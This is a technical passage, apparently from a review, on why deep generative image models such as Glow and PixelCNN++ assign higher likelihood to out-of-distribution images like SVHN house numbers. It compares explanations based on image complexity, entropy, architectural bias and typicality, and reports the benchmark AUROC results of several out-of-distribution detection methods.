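For SVHN, the correction raised the AUROC from 0.083 to 0.950 with Glow and to 0.929 with PixelCNN++. All the strongly inverted pairs rank correctly after the correction. A simpler method, which flags any image whose log-likelihood is far above or below the training average, reached an AUROC of 0.845 for SVHN with Glow but only 0.458 for CelebA.

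The gains are much smaller where the OOD images are about as complex as the training images. With PixelCNN++, the score for CIFAR-100 rose only from 0.526 to 0.535, and the score for TinyImageNet fell from 0.642 to 0.589. Glow's score for CIFAR-100 was higher, at 0.736, but the same detector scored 0.618 on CIFAR-10's test images, where the ideal is 0.5.

The choice of compressor also matters, and one that works for one pair of datasets can fail for another. Glow's AUROC for SVHN was 0.787 using PNG and 0.974 using JPEG2000. When Glow was trained on FashionMNIST and tested on MNIST, JPEG2000 gave 0.493, no better than guessing, while FLIF gave 0.997.

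Osada and colleagues found a larger failure when they reversed the datasets. With a Glow trained on SVHN, likelihood alone separates CIFAR-10 from SVHN almost perfectly, but applying the correction with JPEG2000 lowered the AUROC to 0.081. CIFAR-10 images need many more bits under this Glow than SVHN images do, but their compressed files are also much larger, and subtracting the file size more than cancels the difference. Subtracting compressed file size therefore does not correct every likelihood.

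### Images of equal size and unequal likelihood

Complexity, as measured by compressed size, does not fully explain the likelihood. *Shaken, and Stirred* tested a PixelCNN++ trained on CIFAR-10, using both natural and artificial images. The strong relation between size and likelihood held for natural images but not for single-colour images. The PNG files of the single-colour images were virtually the same size, but their log-likelihoods ranged from about −20,000 to nearly 0, depending on the colour.

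The paper found the reverse in images that repeat a short sequence of random colours row by row. Their compressed sizes ranged from about 250 to 25,000, but their likelihood changed little. The results were similar with JPEG and FLIF, and with whichever compressor produced the smallest file for each image.

Better compression might remove part of this objection. A repeating sequence has a short exact description, so a large file for such an image reflects a weakness of the compressor. But better compression cannot explain why single-colour images differ in likelihood. Each can be described completely in 24 bits, 8 for each colour value, so all of them are equally simple by any reasonable definition. The differences must come from what the model computes for particular colours.

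The usual tests include nothing like these images, and the relation still holds for natural photographs. Complexity can therefore account for most of the ranking of real datasets, but it does not determine the likelihood of an individual image.

### How simplicity affects the two terms

Osada and colleagues examined how a flow gives simpler images higher likelihood. They simplified 1,024 CIFAR-10 test images by averaging blocks of pixels, or made them more complex by adding patches of weak noise. They then scored the images with five flows trained on CIFAR-10: Glow, a constant-volume Glow, ResFlow, its predecessor iResNet, and IDF, a flow for whole numbers whose volume term is always zero.

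In all five, the simpler versions mapped to points closer to the origin, where the Gaussian density is highest. IDF uses a different distribution but showed the same pattern. In Glow, ResFlow and iResNet, which can vary their volume, the volume term rose as well. Simplicity therefore raises both parts of the likelihood in an ordinary Glow. When the volume is fixed, the whole effect appears in the density term, which is consistent with the inversion in Nalisnick's constant-volume Glow.

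This seems to conflict with the original measurement, in which SVHN had a slightly lower Gaussian term than CIFAR-10. Osada and colleagues suggest that unfamiliar images map farther from the origin and simple images map closer to it, and that these two effects nearly cancel for SVHN. They did not measure the effect of unfamiliarity separately, so this remains a hypothesis.

Osada and colleagues also argue from an inequality. It implies that around a simple image, the flow either stretches space strongly or places a large share of the local probability close to the image's mapped point. The first would raise the volume term, and the second would raise the Gaussian term. But the inequality does not determine how much of each occurs. It also relies on a relation between complexity and local spread that they proved only for Gaussian data and otherwise measured in two trained Glow models. The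 experiments with altered images are the better evidence. PixelCNN++ responded to complexity much as the fixed-volume flows did.

### The entropy decomposition

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, gave the most general version of the argument. It needs no compressor and no particular architecture. Let P be the training source, Q the OOD source and M the model. The formula behind maximum likelihood, entropy plus KL divergence, gives the average number of bits that M needs for an image from either source:

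bits for P = H(P) + KL(P, M)

bits for Q = H(Q) + KL(Q, M)

Subtracting the second line from the first gives

bits for P − bits for Q = [H(P) − H(Q)] + [KL(P, M) − KL(Q, M)].

A positive result means that the OOD images have the higher average log-likelihood. The result can be positive even if the model fits P perfectly, so that KL(P, M) is zero, as long as the entropy of P exceeds the entropy of Q by more than KL(Q, M). In the example of the wide and narrow Gaussians, the entropies are 1.42 and 0.73 in natural units, a difference of 0.69. The KL divergence from the narrow source to the wide model is only 0.32, so the narrow source's average log-likelihood is higher by 0.37.

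Nalisnick's Glow models allow a partial calculation for real images. The Glow trained on SVHN uses 2.057 bits per dimension for SVHN test images, so the entropy of SVHN is at most about that. The CIFAR-10 model uses about 1,020 more bits per SVHN image than the SVHN model does, all of them waste, so KL(Q, M) is at least 0.332 bits per dimension. The waste would have had to be at least 1.407 bits per dimension to remove the inversion.

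A single-colour image whose colour is chosen at random has an entropy of exactly 24 bits. Even on the lower reading of Serrà's figures, PixelCNN++ uses at least 768 bits on average to encode one, so about 97% of those bits are unnecessary. These unfamiliar images still receive the highest likelihood in the table because they contain so little information.

A higher average log-likelihood for OOD images does not by itself mean that most of them score higher than most training images. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem use Chebyshev's inequality to bound how often they do. If the gap between random pairs has mean μ and standard deviation s, the OOD image has the higher likelihood in at least 1 − s²/μ² of pairs. With a mean gap of 3,300 bits and a standard deviation of 1,100, for instance, that would be at least 89% of pairs.

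### What entropy leaves open

The decomposition is exact, but nobody has measured its terms for CIFAR-10 and SVHN. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem did no experiments and noted that entropy is hard to estimate in high dimensions. A model's average bits per dimension is only an upper limit on the entropy, and better models keep lowering that limit. Li and colleagues reached 2.35 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10, so Nalisnick's Glow must use at least 1.11 more than the entropy of CIFAR-10, or about 3,400 bits per image. That excess is slightly larger than the 3,300 bits by which SVHN's average log-likelihood exceeds CIFAR-10's. Glow's poor fit to CIFAR-10 may therefore contribute a large part of the gap, and the inversion is not simply the behaviour of a nearly perfect model.

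The derivation also assumes that P and Q can produce the same images. If CIFAR-10's source could never produce a house number, a perfect model would give house numbers zero probability, and KL(Q, M) would be infinite. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem acknowledge that actual models don't give house numbers zero probability, which suggests that poor fit may be part of the problem.

Kim and Yoon, who build on this decomposition, found that adding slight noise to SVHN images, which raises their entropy, removes the inversion. This supports a role for entropy, but noise also makes an image harder to predict for any model that relies on neighbouring pixels.

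The argument also explains only one side of the comparison. High entropy limits the average likelihood of CIFAR-10 images, because a model that spreads its probability over many varied photographs cannot give much to each. No similar limit guarantees a high likelihood for the house numbers in SVHN. If the model used 2 or 5 more bits per dimension than necessary to encode them, the inversion would disappear. Low entropy makes a high likelihood possible for SVHN, but it does not explain why a model trained only on animals and vehicles encodes house numbers so efficiently.

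*Deep Networks Favor Simple Data* reports training a Glow on a single CIFAR-10 image, the one to which a Glow trained on all 50,000 training images gave the lowest likelihood. Although this image was very busy, the new model still ranked simple test images above complex ones. Its ranking had correlations of 0.89 and 0.84 with that of the original Glow at two points in training. For a Glow trained on the 10% of images with the lowest likelihood, the correlation was 1.00 to two decimal places.

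The preference for simple images therefore does not require a large or varied training set, or one that contains simple images. The training data may still have some influence, because a network can learn from the 1,024 pixels of a single picture that neighbouring pixels tend to be similar. But it cannot learn from one image what CIFAR-10 photographs have in common, so most of the ranking must come from the way the network is built or from very basic regularities that it could learn from almost any image.

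## The view that the architecture is the cause

The single-image experiment with Glow suggests that much of the ranking comes from the network, as Kirichenko and colleagues had already argued for flows in 2020. Many different densities fit a training set equally well. In their view, which one training finds depends on the network's inductive bias, the tendency of an architecture and training method to settle on some solutions rather than others. This bias would then also determine which unfamiliar images score high.

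### Many densities fit the same training images

The likelihood objective depends only on the density at the training images. A model that fully maximised it would put all its probability on those images and none on the test images. Real flows instead give training and test images similar likelihoods, so much of their probability lies away from the training images, and the objective does not determine where.

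Kirichenko and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary models of the faces in CelebA. One gives high density to all pictures of faces, including slightly noisy or brightened ones, which is roughly how a person would describe the dataset. The other gives high density to every smooth, structured image, including house numbers, but not to noisy faces. If both give the training photographs the same density, they score equally on the training objective, although only the first would give a house number low density.

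Their Proposition 1 makes the point exact. Take a density p that never exceeds some finite limit, a finite training set, and any finite set of other images, such as the SVHN test images. For any number c, however large, there is another density that equals p at every training image and is at least c at every one of the other images. The proof constructs it:

1. Draw a small ball around each training image. Because p has an upper limit, the probability inside the balls shrinks towards zero as the balls do. Shrink them until they hold at most half of the total, and leave p unchanged inside them.
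2. Draw balls around the other images, with a combined volume of 1/(2c).
3. Move all the remaining probability into these new balls. It amounts to at least 1/2, so the density there is at least 1/2 ÷ 1/(2c) = c.

The proposition proves that training likelihood alone cannot rule out an inversion, but not that this is why real flows give unfamiliar images higher likelihood than familiar ones. The constructed density is zero nearly everywhere, including at almost all test photographs, so it would fail the first check on new images, which real flows pass. The construction also works in the other direction and could just as well give zero probability to images of house numbers.

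A rough calculation supports the thesis better, because it doesn't depend on the training set being finite. Nalisnick and colleagues found that a Glow trained on SVHN needed about 6,319 bits for an image of a house number, which implies at most about 2⁶³¹⁹ typical images of this kind. Their CIFAR-10 model gave each one a probability of about 2⁻⁷³³⁹, so all of them together hold at most about 2⁻¹⁰²⁰ of that model's probability. Moving this amount to photographs of animals and vehicles would improve the training score by far too little for any computer to register, so maximum likelihood training has practically no tendency to move it. Kirichenko and colleagues showed that flows can separate two datasets when trained explicitly to do so, but maximum likelihood training doesn't require this separation.

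Even if the objective leaves this much freedom, Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli (2025), in *Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching*, found that two models trained on different photographs learn similar densities when each has enough training images. They trained two copies of a relative of diffusion models that outputs the log-probability of an image directly. Each copy learned from a separate set of greyscale ImageNet pictures, and both then scored all the pictures in both sets. The copies disagreed widely with 10 or 100 training images each, but with 100,000 each they gave nearly the same value to every picture.

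Something therefore determines the density, at least for images from the training source. It could be the statistics common to the two sets of photographs or the design common to the two networks. Guth and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment does not rule out a bias that both networks share.

### Edges in the latent code

Kirichenko and colleagues looked for the source of the bias inside trained flows, starting with the latent code z, the list of numbers to which a flow maps an image. Each number corresponds to a position in the image, so the code can be displayed as a picture. For a RealNVP trained on FashionMNIST, the code of an MNIST digit looks like noise at first, but the digit's edges are recognisable in it. Averaging the codes of 40 copies of the image, each with different dequantization noise, makes the edges clear. The edges of SVHN house numbers also show up in the codes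 of a RealNVP trained on CelebA.

An invertible function cannot discard an image's edges, so z must retain some trace of them. But a flow that modelled the digits well would turn them into values indistinguishable from random draws. The leftover structure need not lower the likelihood, because the density of a standard Gaussian depends only on the sum of the squared values. Shuffling the values in z would destroy the digit's outline but leave this density unchanged.

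Kirichenko and colleagues conclude that flows encode an image's visual appearance and not its meaning, but one of their experiments suggests a milder conclusion. They encoded images from CelebA, SVHN and CIFAR-10 with a RealNVP trained on CelebA, randomly resampled the numbers belonging to a 10 × 10 square in the middle, and converted the codes back into images. The area around the square was almost unchanged, and a face appeared inside it, even when the original image was a house number. The model had evidently learned something about faces, yet RealNVP models trained on CelebA give most house numbers higher likelihood than most faces.

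In *Understanding Anomaly Detection with Deep Invertible Networks*, Schirrmeister, Ball and colleagues (2020) offer an explanation of how both can be true. Their Glow represents an image as numbers at three scales, from fine detail to coarse shape. When they combined the coarsest numbers from a CIFAR-10 photograph with the finer ones from an image of a house number, the new picture showed the object from the photograph. The coarsest scale therefore holds most of what a person would recognise. But the two finer scales dominate the likelihood, and their contributions rank images almost identically whether the Glow was trained on CIFAR-10 or SVHN.

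### Predicting hidden pixels from their neighbours

Kirichenko and colleagues call the pixels that a coupling layer scales and shifts "masked pixels". Their version of the formula adds the shift before multiplying by the scale, so the negative of the shift is a prediction of the masked pixel. As in the earlier one-dimensional example, accurate predictions allow a large scale and therefore a large volume term.

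In a RealNVP trained on ImageNet, the first coupling layers' predictions of the masked pixels closely matched the input, both for an ImageNet photograph and for a face from CelebA. A small RealNVP with two checkerboard layers, trained only on images of clothes, filled in the masked pixels of MNIST digits just as easily. Its scales were largest in backgrounds and other large patches of one colour, where a pixel is almost certainly the same colour as its neighbours.

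RealNVP's later layers and all of Glow's split the data by channel instead, but a masked pixel's neighbours are still visible to the network. After the squeeze operation, each channel holds a subsampled copy of the image, so the pixels next to a masked one are in the other channels.

*Deep Networks Favor Simple Data* reports a result that fits this account. When CIFAR-10 test images were ranked by Glow's full likelihood, the ranking had a correlation of 0.9975 with the ranking by the volume term alone, compared with 0.588 for the Gaussian term. The images' likelihoods therefore differ almost entirely because of how much the layers could stretch the space around each image.

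### How one layer stores information for the next

Good predictions can also come from sources other than neighbouring pixels. Kirichenko and colleagues replaced the checkerboard masks in a three-layer RealNVP with horizontal masks, so that each layer had to predict one half of the image from the other. They trained the model on FashionMNIST and then gave it an MNIST digit.

The first layer takes the top half of the image and predicts the bottom half poorly, and it seems to leave the bottom half mostly unchanged. The second layer takes this slightly altered bottom half and predicts the top half almost perfectly. A network trained only on clothes cannot infer the top of a digit from its bottom, so the second layer must be using information about the top half that the first layer encoded in the bottom half. The third layer then reconstructs the bottom half in the same way, using information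 the second layer stored in the top half.

Kirichenko and colleagues call this "coupling layer co-adaptation". It arises because the layers are trained together to maximize a single score. The first layer's own prediction adds little to that score, but the layer can raise it by making the second layer's prediction easier. This does not depend on what the image shows, so it also works on digits when the model was trained on shirts.

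Co-adaptation can raise the likelihood of structured images in general, which make up a tiny fraction of all possible images. It cannot raise the likelihood of every image, since the total probability is one, and static scores very badly. How much it contributes in an ordinary RealNVP or Glow is less certain. The demonstration used a very small network with an unusual mask, and Kirichenko and colleagues only hypothesise that checkerboard and channel masks cause the same behaviour. They also designed masks and bottlenecks to obstruct the copying, which is a more direct test than looking at pictures of the layers.

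### The same habit in PixelCNN++

PixelCNN++ has no coupling layers and no latent code of this kind, so its higher likelihoods for unfamiliar images cannot be explained by co-adaptation, though they can be explained by local prediction. In *Shaken, and Stirred*, the model trained on CIFAR-10 predicted SVHN pixels more accurately than CIFAR-10 pixels, and also more confidently, with narrower curves.

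A model trained on FashionMNIST made slightly larger errors on MNIST digits than on clothes, but its predicted distributions were much narrower for the digits, so only its confidence raised their likelihood relative to clothes. The paper attributes this confidence to the digits' black background, which the model can predict from a few preceding pixels.

The paper tested which parts of the network produce these predictions by removing some of them. Its PixelCNN++ has an extra 4 × 4 level inside the 8 × 8 grid of the original design. Each position on this innermost grid covers 8 × 8 pixels, so the level mostly handles relations between distant parts of the image. Removing the 4 × 4 layers noticeably lowered the likelihood of CIFAR-10 images but hardly changed that of SVHN images. Removing the 8 × 8 and 16 × 16 layers as well lowered the likelihood of SVHN images much more. Among the short-cut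 connections, those on the outermost 32 × 32 grid mattered most.

The paper reports each change as a share of the total change from removing all three inner levels, calculated separately for each dataset. A larger share on one dataset therefore doesn't necessarily mean a larger change in bits. For example, if the 4 × 4 layers accounted for 1% of a total loss of 20,000 bits on SVHN and 4% of a total loss of 5,000 bits on CIFAR-10, both datasets would lose 200 bits. Removing layers from a trained network also disrupts the remaining ones, which were trained to work with them, so the changes don't directly measure what the removed layers contributed.

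The 24-pixel network of Zhang and colleagues scored SVHN as well as their full network did, and it avoids the second problem because it had a small window from the start. They conclude that image datasets share local features but not longer-range ones.

*Shaken, and Stirred* also compared how much different models depend on a pixel's surroundings. It replaced the 3 × 3 patch around a pixel with random values, repeated this across each CIFAR-10 test image, and measured the percentage drop in log-likelihood. The drop was largest for PixelCNN++, followed by Glow and then a variational autoencoder.

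### Local correlation is also a fact about images

All of this evidence shows that the networks rely on nearby pixels. Any good model of photographs, whether of animals or of house numbers, has to use the similarity between nearby pixels, because it is present in both. Schirrmeister and colleagues measured this similarity without a neural network. For every pixel, they subtracted the mean of its 3 × 3 neighbourhood from its value. The differences cluster around zero in CIFAR-10, in 80 Million Tiny Images, a huge general collection, and most tightly in SVHN.

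They turned the differences into a crude score by counting how often each size of difference occurs and adding up the logarithms of these frequencies over an image. This score ranked CIFAR-10 and SVHN images much as Glow does, with a correlation above 0.83. Small Glow networks trained on 8 × 8 patches matched Glow's ranking more closely, with a correlation above 0.95. The choice of training set hardly changed the ranking. When full Glow networks were trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN or Tiny Images, the correlation between their rankings was above 0.96 for every pair.

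Schirrmeister and colleagues attribute the high likelihood of unfamiliar images to both the data and the network. All natural images share low-level regularities, which they call the domain prior, and convolutional networks have a model bias that makes them learn these regularities especially well.

Researchers have had the same dispute about diffusion models, which mostly use nearby pixels when they remove noise from an image. *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (Kamb and Ganguli, 2024) attributes this to the narrow filters of convolutional networks. It argues that relying on nearby pixels keeps a network from reaching the ideal solution, which for a finite training set would only reproduce the training images.

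Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues (2025) disagree in *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics*. They calculated the best possible linear denoiser, the Wiener filter, from the covariances between pixels in the training set. This filter splits an image into patterns and keeps a fraction λ²/(λ² + σ²) of each, where λ² is the pattern's variance in the training images and σ² is the variance of the noise. A pattern with nine times the variance of the noise keeps 90% of its strength, and one with a ninth of the noise's variance keeps 10%.

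The filter contains no neural network, yet on CIFAR-10 it uses nearby pixels much as trained networks do. On centred faces, the filter and the networks both used distant pixels, for instance linking one eye to the other. Lukoianov and colleagues could make a network rely on distant pixels of their choosing by imperceptibly editing the training images. In their revised abstract, they conclude that the main role of the architecture is to "capture locality patterns inherent in the data".

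This is good evidence that networks learn locality from images, but weaker evidence against inductive bias in general, because the Wiener filter is the best denoiser only among linear ones. The best unrestricted denoiser for the same data reproduces training images. So the data determine which pixels the model uses only once something has restricted the model. The study also measured denoising, not the likelihood of unfamiliar images.

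### Where the two views still differ

Someone who thinks the data is the cause can accept nearly everything Kirichenko and colleagues observed. The entropy argument didn't explain why a model trained on CIFAR-10 uses so few extra bits to encode house numbers, and local prediction offers an explanation. The two views disagree about whether another network that fit CIFAR-10 equally well would use many more extra bits.

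Models with other designs mostly rank images the same way, though their rankings should differ if the particular design of RealNVP and Glow were responsible. In *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data*, PixelCNN++'s ranking of CIFAR-10 test images had a correlation of 0.75 with that of iGPT, whose transformer architecture does not restrict it to nearby pixels, and 0.89 with that of a diffusion model trained on ImageNet. Glow, iGPT and PixelCNN++ also gave the lowest likelihood to the same one of the 50,000 training photographs. Any bias responsible must therefore be one that very different networks share, and coupling layers can only be one way of expressing it.

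The paper also tested how much of the ranking appears before training or after training on very few images. The table gives the correlation between each of these rankings and the ranking by the same type of network trained on all of CIFAR-10. Where there are two figures, they come from two points in training.

| Training images | Glow | iGPT | PixelCNN++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 0.48 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
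| The 10% with the lowest likelihood | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.80, 0.94 | 0.91, 0.98 |
| The single image with the lowest likelihood | 0.89, 0.84 | 0.96, 0.94 | 0.13, 0.13 |

Even before training, Glow assigns somewhat higher likelihood to simple images, which is strong evidence for a bias in its architecture. iGPT and PixelCNN++ show no such tendency before training, so they acquire it by learning from images. This does not refute Kirichenko and colleagues, who count the training procedure as part of inductive bias.

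PixelCNN++ does not learn the ranking from one image. When trained on a single image, it instead gave higher likelihoods to pictures with similar colour and texture, perhaps because it had overfitted to those features. It therefore needs some variety in its training data to produce the ranking, although 5,000 unusually busy photographs are enough.

The views also make different predictions about a network that cannot easily use neighbouring pixels. Schirrmeister and colleagues built a Glow with fully connected layers in place of convolutions and trained it on FashionMNIST. Its AUROC against MNIST was 0.81, compared with 0.15 for the convolutional version, so the same training images no longer produced an inversion. But it also fit those images much worse, needing 4.8 bits per dimension compared with 2.9 for the convolutional Glow. The result therefore cannot refute the data view, which predicts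 an inversion only for models that fit the training images well.

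## The view that high density is the wrong test

The explanations so far attribute the high density to the images or the networks. Some researchers argue instead that high density on unfamiliar images need not be an error, because the density at a point does not measure whether the point belongs to a distribution. In high dimensions, nearly all draws from a distribution can fall far from its densest points.

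### Where draws from a Gaussian fall

A standard Gaussian with 3,072 dimensions, one for each colour value in a CIFAR-10 image, has its highest density at the centre, where every value is 0. The squared distance of a draw from the centre is the sum of 3,072 squared values that average 1 each, so the distance is about √3,072 ≈ 55.4. Chance variations largely cancel in such a long sum, so the distance has a standard deviation of only about 0.7. Practically every draw lies between 52 and 59 from the centre.

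The log-density falls by half the squared distance from the centre, so the centre is about 1,536 nats (natural-logarithm units) above a typical draw. That is 2,216 bits, or 0.72 bits per dimension. A detector that flags low density would rate the centre as the most familiar point, even though draws almost never land near it.

Draws almost never land near the centre because the region around it has so little volume. A thin shell at the usual distance from the centre has 2³⁰⁷² times the volume of one at half that distance, if each shell's thickness is proportional to its radius. The density in the outer shell is lower by a factor of only 2¹⁶⁶², so it receives about 2¹⁴¹⁰ times as many draws.

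Models that assign probabilities to whole-number pixel values, such as PixelCNN++, can behave in the same way. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads, which is about 2²³⁴ times as probable as any particular sequence with 600 heads. But there are so many sequences with about 600 heads that nearly every run of 1,000 tosses produces one of them.

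The region where nearly all draws fall is the typical set. The standard definition includes every x whose negative log-density is close to its average over draws, the entropy H:

|−log p(x) − H| ≤ ε

For the Gaussian, this is a shell with a radius of about 55.4.

### The typicality test

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) conjectured in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* that deep density models resemble this Gaussian. They pointed out that a Glow trained on CIFAR-10 never generates anything like a house number. Their FashionMNIST model never generated an all-black image, even though that image has very high density.

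They turned the definition of the typical set into a test for a batch of M images:

ε̂ = |average of −log p(x) over the batch − H|

1. Estimate H by averaging −log p(x) over the training images.
2. Draw 50 random batches of M images from held-out in-distribution images, and compute ε̂ for each.
3. Set the threshold at the value that 99% of these batches stay below.
4. Flag a new batch as OOD if its ε̂ exceeds the threshold.

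Unusually high likelihood now counts against a batch as much as unusually low likelihood. Batches matter because the likelihoods of single images vary widely. Suppose familiar images average 3.5 bits per dimension with a standard deviation of 0.6, and house numbers average 2.4. A typical house number is then less than two standard deviations from the familiar average, which is not unusual. But the average of 25 familiar images has a standard deviation of only 0.12, so the average of 25 house numbers is about nine standard deviations away.

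The table gives the share of OOD batches that the test flagged. It wrongly flagged at most 5% of in-distribution batches.

| Model and training images | OOD images | M = 2 | M = 10 | M = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glow, CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow, CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | 64% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow, SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow, ImageNet | SVHN | 78% | 100% | 100% |
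| Glow, ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 2% | 20% | 74% |
| Glow, FashionMNIST | MNIST | 14% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow, FashionMNIST | NotMNIST | 8% | 69% | 100% |
| Gated PixelCNN, FashionMNIST | MNIST | 56% | 100% | 100% |
| Gated PixelCNN, FashionMNIST | NotMNIST | 1% | 1% | 1% |

With batches of ten images, the test detects the unfamiliar images in both of the original cases where they received higher likelihood than familiar ones. It also works when the model is trained on SVHN and CIFAR-10 is unfamiliar, a case where reversing the likelihood score fails. But every image in the batch must come from the same source, and a detector in routine use may have to find a single unfamiliar image among many familiar ones.

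The test cannot reliably separate datasets that have similar likelihoods. The Gated PixelCNN's likelihoods for clothes and NotMNIST letters overlapped almost perfectly, so larger batches did not help. With a Glow trained on CelebA, the average likelihood of the CIFAR images was even closer to the expected value than that of CelebA's own test images, so no threshold could reject the CIFAR images and keep the faces. With CIFAR-10 as the training set and CIFAR-100 as the OOD set, the test flagged only about 20% of batches, even with 150 images in each. Nalisnick and colleagues called this a fundamental limitation of using likelihoods.

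### Is the shell the explanation?

RealNVP and Glow map images to a Gaussian, so one could apply the Gaussian example directly and flag images whose latent codes lie too far from the shell at radius 55.4. Nalisnick and colleagues also tried this "annulus method", but it missed most of the inverted pairs. It flagged only 35% of SVHN batches of 25 images with the Glow trained on CIFAR-10, and no MNIST batches with the Glow trained on FashionMNIST.

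The original inversion is also too large for the shell to explain fully. SVHN's average advantage over CIFAR-10 in the 2018 experiment was 1.075 bits per dimension, but even an image that Glow mapped exactly to the centre would gain only 0.72 from the Gaussian term. At least the remainder has to come from the volume term, and in that experiment the entire advantage did.

Another weakness of the annulus method is that it reduces the whole code to its length, as Osada, Takahashi and colleagues (2022) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Reconstruction Error and Typicality-Based Penalty*. In five dimensions, the vector (√5, 0, 0, 0, 0) has exactly the typical length but does not look like five independent draws from a bell curve. The problem is worse in 3,072 dimensions, where a code could have the typical length with a single entry of 55.4 and zeros everywhere else.

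The successful version of the test also may not measure typicality under the model. It checks whether new images have about the same likelihood as the training images, but a model's typical set depends on its own samples, so H should be the average over those samples. When Nalisnick and colleagues estimated H that way, the test mostly got worse. The share of SVHN pairs flagged by the Glow trained on ImageNet fell from 78% to 29%, and the share of NotMNIST batches flagged at M = 25 by the Glow trained on FashionMNIST fell from 100% to zero. The successful version is useful whether or not typical sets explain the inversion.

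### Patterns in the prediction errors

In *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020) developed a test for single images based on whether a model's errors are correlated. For each colour value, they subtract PixelCNN++'s average prediction, given the earlier values, from the true value and divide by the usual size of the error. If the average predictions are right for the training source, the errors on familiar images are uncorrelated, like white noise, because any remaining correlation could be used to improve the predictions. The errors on unfamiliar images keep more structure. For example, the outline of a face is easier to see in the errors of a PixelCNN++ trained on CIFAR-10 than in those of one trained on CelebA.

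The test statistic, due to Box and Pierce, is

Q = d × Σ ρₗ²

where d is 3,072 and ρₗ is the correlation between errors that are l places apart in the sequence. A higher Q means a more unusual image. Wang and colleagues used only multiples of 96, up to 1,200, because 96 places separate a colour value from the same colour one row below. In white noise each term is about 1 on average, while a correlation of just 0.1 contributes about 31.

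They also ran the test with a plain multivariate Gaussian fitted to the pixels. The table compares AUROCs for single images. The two-sided test flags images whose likelihood is far above or below the in-distribution median. The deep model is PixelCNN++, except for TinyImageNet, where it is PixelSNAIL, a related autoregressive network.

| Training images | OOD images | Deep model: likelihood | Deep model: two-sided | Deep model: white noise | Gaussian: likelihood | Gaussian: white noise |
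|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.16 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.02 | 0.95 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.97 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.15 | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.03 | 0.99 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.90 |
| TinyImageNet | SVHN | 0.05 | 0.93 | 0.62 | 0.00 | 0.99 |
| TinyImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 0.28 | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.11 | 0.92 |

The plain Gaussian shows the inversion even more strongly than the deep networks, so it does not require convolutions, coupling layers or anything else specific to deep learning. Wang and colleagues also conclude that a failed likelihood test does not prove that the model is badly calibrated. In their settings, the same PixelCNN++ that gives most house numbers higher likelihood than most photographs also produces errors that distinguish the two.

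That conclusion is stronger than the white-noise test supports. The test uses only the average predictions, so it can succeed even if the density on house numbers is badly wrong. A model also needs to learn very little to pass, since the Gaussian succeeds while capturing only how pairs of colour values vary together. The test detects unfamiliar texture much better than unfamiliar subjects. When Wang and colleagues used CIFAR-100 as the OOD set, after removing the classes that overlap with CIFAR-10, the test's AUROC was only 0.58 with PixelCNN++ and 0.60 with the Gaussian.

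In a separate experiment, the inversion was correct. Wang and colleagues trained PixelCNN++ on 80,000 images generated by a variational autoencoder, whose density they could estimate closely. They made outliers by setting half of the autoencoder's latent code to zero, which moves an image towards the dense centre. The autoencoder gave these outliers higher density than its ordinary samples, and PixelCNN++ reproduced that ordering. However, Wang and colleagues chose the outliers to have this property, so the experiment does not show that images of house numbers share it.

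In *The Signal in the Noise*, Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026) revive the latent-space test, but use more than the length of the code. They treat one image's latent code as thousands of separate draws from a bell curve. One statistic tests whether the values follow the curve, and another, based on the code's frequency spectrum, tests whether they are correlated. The score is the more extreme of the two results. The code with a single entry of 55.4 would fail this check. Bomatter and colleagues report that their method consistently outperforms the typicality test, which in their analysis keeps some of likelihood's biases. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) similarly criticizes typicality and related corrections for reducing everything the model has learned to one or a few numbers.

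### Densities depend on coordinates

A more basic objection applies even in one dimension and with a perfect model. Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that whether an object is an anomaly should not depend on how it is represented. An invertible function preserves all the information in a representation, so a method with unlimited data should classify the object the same way before and after the function is applied. Density does not meet this requirement because, by the change-of-variables formula, it falls wherever the new coordinates spread points apart.

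*Anomaly Detection under Coordinate Transformations* (Kasieczka, Mastandrea and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a standard Gaussian variable x. A linear change, such as y = 2x + 5 or dividing pixel values by 256, does not alter how points rank by density. The change y = e⁻ˣ has slope −y, so the density of y is the density of x divided by y. The table shows the result for five points. Its last column uses u, the probability of drawing a value below x (the cumulative distribution function).

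| x | Density of x | y = e⁻ˣ | Density of y | u | Density of u |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.054 | 7.39 | 0.007 | 0.023 | 1 |
| −1 | 0.242 | 2.72 | 0.089 | 0.159 | 1 |
| 0 | 0.399 | 1.00 | 0.399 | 0.500 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.242 | 0.37 | 0.658 | 0.841 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.054 | 0.14 | 0.399 | 0.977 | 1 |

In the original coordinate, −2 and 2 have the same density, which is much lower than the density at 0. In terms of y, the point that was at 2 is exactly as dense as the point that was at 0 and about 55 times as dense as the point that was at −2, even though the change of coordinate has not made any draw more or less frequent.

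The cumulative distribution function is the extreme case. It makes u uniform between 0 and 1, so every point has density 1. Nielsen and Winther's flow form of PixelCNN++ does the same for images. Neither a density threshold nor the typicality test can separate any two points in these coordinates, because the negative log density is 0 everywhere and equals the entropy.

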